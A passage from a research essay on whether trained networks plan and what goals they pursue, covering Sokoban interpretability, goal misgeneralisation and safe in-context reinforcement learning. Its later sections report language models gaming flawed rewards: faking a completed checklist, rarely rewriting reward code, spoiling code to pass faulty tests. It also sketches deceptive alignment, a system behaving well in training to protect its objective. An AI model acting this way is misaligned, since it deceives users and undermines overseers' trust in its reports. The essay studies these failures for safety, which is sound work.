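| Last round | Model-free player tends to | Model-based player tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common route, no reward | Switch | Switch |
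| Rare route, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare route, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

The DeepMind network showed the model-based pattern, so by the usual standards of neuroscience, a model-free algorithm had trained a network that planned. The network played at chance level without the reward input.

### Four lines that do the same

Akam, Costa and Dayan pointed out in 2015, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, that a model-free system can show the same pattern if it has a suitable representation of its current state. This can happen easily, because the last column of the table is a complete strategy in itself. The player repeats its choice if the common route led to a reward or the rare route did not, and otherwise switches. This strategy takes four lines, and the player needs to remember only the last round.

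A player who follows the rule also does well. Suppose again that X is generous. The player wins on 90% of visits to X and wins nothing on 90% of visits to Y, and the rule selects action 1 after either outcome. So from the second round on, the player picks the better action 90% of the time and wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of rounds. A player who knew the generous state from the start would win 70%, and one who chose at random would win 50%.

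The rule doesn't predict where an action leads or what it is worth. Model-free training can learn the rule by treating each of the four kinds of round as a separate situation and strengthening whichever action does better next. The LSTM's memory lets the network tell these situations apart. A slightly better player would keep a running tally, adding a point for action 1 whenever X gives a reward or Y gives none. This is the strategy for the bandits with linked arms, and it doesn't involve looking ahead either.

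Wang and colleagues suspect that their network worked in a similar way. The routes were the same in every game, so training could build them into the network's responses. If the routes had also changed between games, the network would have had to learn them, and it would have been harder to pass the experiment by following a rule. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a method that calculates values from a known model. They expect training on varied but structured tasks to produce something that is neither clearly model-free nor clearly model-based.

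### A transformer that prepares its answers

Since two different mechanisms can produce the same choices, later researchers looked inside the networks. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer on navigation tasks inspired by rodent experiments. It received a record of an agent exploring an environment, then a position in that environment, and had to choose the next move. The outer learner was supervised, as for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, so the transformer learned from correct answers instead of rewards. At test, every location had a new code of random numbers, so the transformer could not simply recognise places from training.

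In one family of tasks, the reward was hidden in a five-by-five grid. Once the record included a single visit to the reward, the transformer reached it almost as efficiently as possible. In over 60% of test runs, it took shortcuts that were not in the record, compared with 2% for random choices. The other family consisted of branching mazes, with 127 locations in the test maze. In both families, the transformer beat Q-learning, a model-free method that learns a value for each action in each state, even though Q-learning went over the same record many times.

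Fang and Rajan found little sign that the transformer planned its shortcuts, although shortcuts look like planning. A planner would need the recorded steps between its position and the reward, but the transformer's choices depended mainly on records from near the two ends of the route. It still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to the intermediate steps at the moment of choice.

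They didn't find standard model-free learning either. In the grid, they could read the values of locations from the transformer's activations, but they could do so more accurately when they defined value by straight-line distance to the reward. This suggests that the activations held something like a map. In the branching mazes, they could read the values only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the transformer through the whole maze.

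The two families seem to have led to different methods. In the grid, the transformer appears to calculate the angle from its own position to the reward and move in that direction. If the reward is three squares to the right and one up, moving right is a good choice, and the transformer doesn't need to trace a path to find it.

In the branching maze, moving deeper is the right choice at only six of the 127 locations, those on the route from the entrance to the reward. Everywhere else, the right move is back towards the entrance. As the transformer processes the record, it marks whether each recorded step is on the route to the reward. It stores these intermediate results in the activations for each entry in the context. To choose a move, the transformer looks up the entries for its current location. If they are marked as on the route, it follows the route, and otherwise it heads back. In the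 final layer, the entries for the current location were enough to produce the right choice.

This is better evidence against planning at the moment of choice than against planning altogether. Many planning methods link steps backwards from a goal, and this still counts as calculating consequences if the network does it early and stores the result. The input's layout also encourages early calculation, because the record comes first and the transformer has to process it before the starting point is given. However, a branching maze has only one direct route between any two places, so the network can mark that route without comparing alternatives.

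Fang and Rajan contrast their findings with the model-based interpretation of the 2016 experiment, but they say training may produce more conventional planning in other settings. The best candidate for such planning is a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind used a model-free algorithm to train recurrent networks to play the game (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). The best network had three layers of LSTM units arranged in a grid, like the board. It ran through all three layers three times before each move, which gave it nine layers of computation.

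After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of the standard levels reserved for testing. A large network without memory solved 96%, and an agent with a separate model for simulating its moves solved 84%. The network also solved considerably more levels when the researchers made it wait at the start of each one, which gave it extra time to compute.

Guez and colleagues used these results to argue that the network behaves like a planner. They avoided a definition based on internal mechanisms because it might exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. Their results therefore can't show whether the network meets the strict definition of a mesa-optimiser.

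### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never".

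The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. Some of these paths changed as the network ran. In one example, the network seemed to replace an obvious but blocked route with a longer one, and in another it reassigned a box to a different target.

To find out whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues tried to change them. They built levels with a short and a long solution. On the squares of the short route, they shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with "never". They also changed the activations to steer the agent towards the start of the long route. When applied to the network's last layer, these changes made the agent walk the longer way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the longer way in 80.6%. Random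 changes of a similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), reports similar tests on much harder levels. One probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the activations to match a different box move altered the agent's behaviour about half the time on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Many failures involved moves that would have trapped a box, which the network tended not to make. The plan in the activations therefore influences the network's moves without fully determining them.

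The same researchers examined why extra time helps. Six steps of waiting raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the plan became longer and more accurate during the wait. In levels that the network could solve only with this extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait. Waiting gave it time to detect that a promising first move would block the rest of the solution.

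The network had also learned to gain time for planning. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the circles with waiting. Some circles may have been accidents, but most seem to have given the network time to improve its plan.

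### How a path forms

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the mechanism through the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid of activations laid over the board. Of these, 59 hold parts of a path. For example, a high activation on one square of a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will later move right from that square. When the researchers cleared what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while clearing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

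The weights that connect these channels extend the paths. The weights for moving right, for example, activate the next square to the right, which is where a box that moves right ends up. The weights therefore contain part of a transition model, which describes where each action leads, even though the training algorithm had no such model. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet.

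Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which the same weights carry back along the path. This erases the steps that led to the obstacle and lets another direction replace them. In one level, the researchers forced the activation at a wall to be positive. The network could no longer abandon the failed path, so it planned a route through the wall.

In a test level with two good routes for a box, down then right or right then down, both routes appeared in the activations at first. Channels for different directions suppress one another, so once one route had a slight advantage, the other soon disappeared. Removing the connections that cause this suppression kept both routes active.

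The detailed analysis covers one trained network, but the main features also appeared in four others. The three studies of the network's internals share an author, so they are not fully independent.

### Planning in a known game is not learning a new one

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board, each push has a predictable effect, and the rules are the same in every level. The best move depends only on the current board, so a perfect player wouldn't need to remember anything between moves. A player on a slot machine with unknown payoff rates, however, has to remember past results to do better than guessing.

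When the Sokoban network is given extra thinking time, it receives the same picture repeatedly, but its plan improves because it is working out the consequences of information it already has. A bandit player that skipped ten pulls would gain no information about the arms. Both networks improve with frozen weights and changing activations, but only the bandit player improves through experience of a new task.

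An agent could both learn from new evidence and plan, as a person does who explores an unfamiliar town and then plans a route across it. None of the networks examined here clearly does both. Fang and Rajan's transformer learns the layout of a new maze, but it doesn't appear to plan a path when it chooses an action. The transformers that run temporal-difference learning also learn from new evidence, but they only estimate values. The Sokoban network has the clearest internal plans, but it has only ever needed one set of rules. It revised its plans when Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear during play, but it could see the walls change.

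A fairer test would change something the agent could discover only by acting. For example, researchers could let it pull boxes as well as push them, without any sign of this on the board. If its internal paths began to include pulls after it discovered that it could pull, the network would be learning a model within a task and planning with it. The network would probably have to train on many versions of the rules first.

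### Which networks search, and for what?

The networks meet different parts of the definition of a mesa-optimiser, which requires both internal search and an explicit objective.

| Network | Compares alternatives internally? | Works out where actions lead? | Explicit objective? | Learns a new task from experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' two-step player | Not shown | Not shown | Not found | Yes |
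| Fang and Rajan's transformer | Not shown | Partly, while processing the record | Not found | Yes |
| Sokoban network | Yes, at least between partial routes | Partly | Disputed | Not shown |

The Sokoban network is clearly the strongest candidate for planning. It develops more than one route, drops those that run into obstacles, and chooses among the rest. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel search from both ends, though their evidence for the comparison, and for the claim that the network evaluates plans, comes mostly from examples. Later work on the network's weights identified a mechanism that supports their account.

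The objective is harder to find. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to read the value of each plan from the activations and failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the network is a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment. They now interpreted the path activations as a learned value function. Targets raise the activations for certain moves, obstacles lower them for others, and the network usually follows the more active route.

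The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a long solution should have a lower value than a short one, but these activations don't reflect the length of a plan. The network still tends to choose short routes without comparing their lengths, because paths grow only a few squares at a time and the shorter one usually connects first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

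The network produces a separate estimate of future reward, and the researchers think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. The estimate was useful for training, but the network doesn't use it to choose moves.

The experiments that changed the path activations can't resolve the disagreement. Raising the activation for a move makes the agent more likely to take it, as we would expect if the activation is a score. But the same activation records that the move is part of the plan, so the experiment may have just changed the plan. To establish that the network has an explicit objective, researchers would need to change how it ranks two routes without changing the routes themselves.

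## What goal does an inner learner pursue?

Researchers can read and change the Sokoban network's plans, but they still don't know what objective, if any, those plans serve. For safety, that objective may matter more than whether a network plans at all, since an agent that learns quickly can do more harm if it pursues the wrong goal.

Hubinger and colleagues use "base objective" for the measure by which training selects a network, which in reinforcement learning is usually expected reward. They use "mesa-objective" for the measure by which a mesa-optimiser selects its own actions or plans. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training selects networks only by their behaviour, so it will keep any mesa-objective that leads to high reward in the training tasks.

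Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and nothing otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn exactly the same reward. At test, the doors are blue and the mazes contain red objects that aren't doors. If the agent navigates skilfully to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, which means that its mesa-objective agreed with the base objective in training but not elsewhere. (It might also just get lost, which would be an ordinary failure to generalise.)

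Training on more mazes with red doors would not help. Even when the training data show what the reward depends on, training may be unable to select for an agent that pursues it. Suppose a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that maximises light and an agent that maximises button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward and training does not favour either.

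This kind of failure differs from choosing the wrong reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "goal misspecification" for a badly chosen reward and "goal misgeneralisation" for a wrong goal learned despite a correct reward. In its example of goal misgeneralisation, an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, because the two coincided in training. A system can have both problems.

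### Separating the reward from its substitutes

Many frozen-weight learners also receive their reward as an input. Once training stops, the base objective can no longer change the weights, but the network still receives a number that always matched that objective in training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training can build information about the base objective into the mesa-objective, or the network can get that information from its input and use it to pursue some other objective.

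The bandit player might therefore choose arms to increase the number on its reward input. If a light had come on with every win in training, it might pursue the light instead. Or it might have no represented goal, just rules that turn past choices and rewards into an action. The network played at chance level without the number, so we know the number matters, but this doesn't show that the number is its goal, because a simple rule would need it too.

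A test could make these signals disagree after the weights are frozen. Suppose an agent has trained on the red doors and always saw a 1 on its reward input when it reached a red door. The test maze contains a blue door, a red ball and a grey box, and the experimenters set the input to show a 1 only at the box. The agent starts with an empty memory and plays the same maze many times, so it can find out what happens at each object.

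| Where the agent settles | What it appears to follow |
|---|---|
| Grey box | The number on its reward input |
| Red ball | Redness, which went with reward in training |
| Blue door | What training rewarded |
| Nowhere in particular | No goal that this test can detect |

The agent's first trip would mainly reveal habits from training, and later trips would show which signal it learns from. Even if it settled at the box, it might be treating the number as evidence about where the real reward is, rather than as the thing to maximise, because the number was always correct in training. To tell these apart, some training mazes would need faulty displays and a sign that they were faulty. An agent that recognised the sign and still went to the box would be pursuing the number itself. A simple rule such as "return to where the number was high" could also lead it to the box, and ruling that out would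 require looking inside the network.

### The agent that followed a bad guide

Rohin Shah, who had objected to Scholl's reading of the bandit results, later co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which describes an experiment close to this test. The paper examined an agent that another team had trained in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed at random between episodes. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could see its past rewards.

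In training, a guide sometimes visited the spheres in the right order and then disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the guide, remember the order and continue alone. It never received a reward specifically for following, although training also included a separate task, predicting the guide's position.

At test, the researchers replaced the guide with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a very bad order and never disappeared. The agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly. It scored far below random play, which usually earned 0 or 1. It still moved competently around obstacles, so the low score did not come from losing the ability to navigate. By contrast, when the researchers turned its view of the world upside down, it got stuck in one place.

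Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Under their definition, the network must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but behave as though it had a different goal. The network doesn't have to represent a goal or search internally, so the result doesn't show that the agent is a mesa-optimiser with "follow the guide" as its mesa-objective.

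The agent may also have drawn the wrong conclusion about its task, since no guide in training had ever been wrong. Suppose a Bayesian learner assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the guide being bad, and each penalty is 100 times as likely with a bad guide as with a good one. This probability rises to about 50% after three penalties and about 99% after four. But a learner that assigned zero probability to bad guides could follow the guide forever, even if reward were its only goal.

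The right remedy depends on whether an agent predicts outcomes wrongly or scores them wrongly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of what its actions lead to. Improving that model will improve the agent's behaviour if the model is the problem, but could make it worse if the agent scores outcomes wrongly, because the agent will pursue the wrong outcomes more competently.

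A sharper test of the agent with the guide would let it learn the correct order from a good guide, then swap in the anti-expert during the same episode. The agent can remember the order, which never changes within an episode. If it ignored the anti-expert, it probably failed earlier because it had no alternative to following. If it abandoned the correct order it had learned, following the guide would look much more like its goal. The team that trained the agent suggested training with a wider range of guides, which could help in either case.

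In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the mistake came from the context rather than from training. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue about arithmetic. Each sum contained two unknown letters, and the model asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns well, but when asked for 6 + 2, it tended to reply "What's 6?"

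The prompt also told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values, but the ten examples fitted "always ask a question first" just as well. The habit of asking first is easier to explain as a wrong inference about the task than as a lasting goal, because it came entirely from a few lines of text that someone could delete.

### Language models that learn to game a score

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) found in *Honesty to Subterfuge* that language models given a flawed reward used it very effectively, whereas the agent in the guide experiment failed to use a correct one.

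In one task, a user asks the model to check whether everything on a list was done before an expensive experiment began. The model was responsible for some of the items and hasn't done them. It gets a reward of 1 if it makes the list look complete and −1 if it doesn't. After seeing a low score, the model reflects on how to do better and tries again. Its earlier attempts and reflections stay in the context, and its weights don't change.

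GPT-4o-mini never gamed this task in 10,000 single attempts, but with feedback it did so in 2% of 512 runs. Extra attempts alone can't explain this, because with no cases in 10,000, the true rate per attempt is very probably below 0.03%, and even ten separate attempts would succeed less than 0.3% of the time. GPT-4o gamed the task in 0.2% of single attempts. Among the other models, which included OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, the rate with feedback reached 97%, although each o1 model had only 32 runs. More capable models generally found the trick more often and after fewer attempts.

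In the most extreme task, however, a model could raise its score only by rewriting the code that calculated its reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested two models on this task, and neither rewrote the code through feedback alone. GPT-4o-mini did so in rare cases after the researchers trained it on high-scoring attempts found with this feedback, but that training had changed its weights.

The models correctly inferred that an honest answer would score badly. But the score conflicted with the user's request, and the models followed the score. This is misspecification, with the bad objective supplied in the context. It isn't clear that the models valued the score for its own sake. They were told in the prompt that they were in reinforcement learning training and were then asked how they could improve, so they could reasonably have taken raising the score to be the task. In some transcripts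 the model openly planned to deceive, while in others it tried to help by finishing the remaining items, even though it had been told in the prompt that it was too late.

The tasks also offered no honest way to get a high score. They therefore show that models can discover cheating through feedback, but not how often models would cheat if they could also score well honestly.

These models were from 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave newer models faulty test cases as feedback on their programming. The models could edit their code but not the tests, and even the latest ones often exploited the faulty feedback. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced some of this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The cause is again uncertain. A model that spoils correct code to pass a faulty test may be chasing the score, or it may have concluded that the test shows what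 the user wants. Telling the model which test is wrong would help to distinguish these explanations.

The agent with the guide ignored the reward in its input and followed a habit that had worked in training, while the language models followed the score instead of the user's request. So we can't assume that a frozen network will always follow or always ignore the reward it is shown.

### Adding costs to the context

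If an agent follows what it sees in its context, one response is to show it more of what people care about. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a cost after each action as well as a reward. A user sets a budget δ for the total cost of an episode. Training then looks for weights that

maximise E[ Σₖ G(τₖ) ], subject to E[ C(τₖ) ] ≤ δ for every episode k

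where τₖ is the agent's k-th episode on a new task, G its total reward, C its total cost and E the average over chance. The limit covers every episode, so the agent has to be careful while it is still learning about the task.

The SCARED method penalises training episodes that go over budget. The penalty grows for as long as the worst episode remains over budget. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent chooses actions based on its record of rewards and costs and its remaining budget. In one experiment, the goals and obstacles were hidden in a grid, near the centre during training and near the edges during testing. Other experiments used simulated robots.

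Moeini and colleagues report that reward rose and cost fell as the context grew. With the same weights, the agent also acted more boldly when its cost budget was larger. A user can therefore adjust some of the agent's behaviour through its input, without finding the part of the network that controls it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same basic setting, with a remaining budget that shrinks as the agent incurs costs.

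However, the limit applies only to the average. An agent that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of twenty, and none in the rest, has an average cost of 5, which is within a budget of 10. The cost signal also has to measure the right thing. And if an agent can't see a hazard until it touches it, as in some of these tests, it may have to incur some cost to learn where the hazard is.

Training a transformer to copy safe learning algorithms has worked less well. In earlier tests of this approach, its total reward stayed below zero in two running tasks, and it rarely reached the goal in a driving task. Kwon and Moeini, with colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve it. They trained the transformer on a teacher that explores more when it has more budget left, and they added an explicit correction that changes the probability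 of each action a:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(−λ × predicted cost of a)

Suppose two actions are equally likely, with predicted costs of 0 and 1. With λ = 0, both probabilities stay at 50%, but with λ = 2, the probability of the higher-cost action falls to about 12%. After each episode, λ rises if the agent's total cost was over its budget and falls if it was under, but never goes below zero.

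This correction lowered the average cost in all five test environments, but it also lowered the final reward in four. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget, partly because it is based only on the cost of the next step. But unlike anything inside the network, λ is a single number in ordinary code, so an engineer can read, change or limit it.

### Testing an agent that changes with its history

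An agent that behaves well at the start of a task may behave differently later, even though its weights are the same. GPT-4o-mini never misbehaved in the 10,000 single attempts at the checklist task, but a few rounds of feedback were enough to make it do so. Hubinger and colleagues note that running a system for longer, or giving it more memories, is itself a change from its training conditions.

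Shah and colleagues found a simple case in a small grid world, where an agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. The agent could also pick up shields that destroyed monsters. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200. The 25-step agent could see the whole grid and wasn't a clear example of frozen-weight learning, but it failed only because the episode ran longer than in training.

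Clearing an agent's memory removes a bad strategy it has picked up, but also removes anything useful it has learned. It also leaves in place the tendency to learn the bad strategy again. Every run of the checklist task began with a fresh context, and some models still discovered the trick in most runs. A reset can also remove a safeguard. In Kwon and colleagues' method, λ returns to zero at the start of each deployment, so the agent may have to overspend again before the correction takes effect.

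Inspecting the weights isn't enough either. Two copies of a network with identical weights can behave differently if one has learned from good feedback and the other from bad. An auditor would also need the context or activations, and even a context of readable text doesn't show how the network will use it.

A good reply to all this is that a network with frozen weights is a fixed policy, so in principle people can test it on every history it might encounter. They can also save a history, change one entry and see what the agent does next. This is much harder with a system whose weights keep changing.

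Complete testing is feasible for a small problem. On a two-armed machine, each pull has four possible results, a win or a loss on either arm. Ten pulls give 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, which a computer could easily check, but 100 pulls give about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If the network used only the number of wins and losses on each arm, 100 pulls would give just 176,851 cases to check. But trained networks often respond to the order of the results as well, as the tests of posterior sampling showed.

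A language model has far more possible histories, so testers have to sample them. Finding no failures in ten thousand samples is evidence of a low failure rate only for histories like those sampled. The checklist task results show how misleading this can be when testers sample first attempts but users give feedback. Testers do better if they run agents for as long as the agents will run in real use, include misleading rewards and guides, and deliberately search for histories that cause failures.

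Even this might not catch what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser behaves well in training so that training won't change its objective. Such a system would need an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the updates will eventually stop. It could then look for signs, including in its own memory, that they had stopped. The experiments with the guide and the checklist don't test for deceptive alignment.

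### Why don't people fail more often?

Scholl's puzzle, why people don't regularly suffer catastrophic conflicts between the dopamine system and the learner it may train, drew several answers.

One reader replied that they do, because humanity is a catastrophic failure of inner alignment. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but hardly anyone aims at that or could define it properly. Hubinger and colleagues use the same comparison, though they warn against taking it too far. They suggest that it was easier for evolution to produce people who pursue substitutes such as food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

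Scholl accepted that people might have failed by evolution's standard, but he was asking about conflicts inside the brain. By "catastrophic" he meant leading to death. He thought addiction, compulsions and everyday self-defeating behaviour might be such conflicts, but they seldom killed people. Anorexia seemed to him the clearest candidate for one that sometimes did. He wondered whether brains have some mechanism that restrains their inner learners.

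According to one reply, such a conflict needn't look like a malfunction. If so, the only sign of it might be that people have a wider variety of aims than their genes would explain. Another participant compared this to Russia, which went through a revolution, a civil war and purges but, from the outside, remained a state that defended its territory and tried to extend its influence.

A simpler explanation for the lack of deaths is that people whose brains regularly led them to an early death would have left fewer descendants. Evolution would therefore have removed the worst failures whether or not brains have a special safeguard. Training can likewise remove failures that show up during training, but not those that appear only in new conditions. Contraception is a new condition for evolution, and many people now decide not to have children. These people function well but fail completely at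 reproduction, the standard that shaped them, and Scholl's definition of catastrophe wouldn't count this as a failure.
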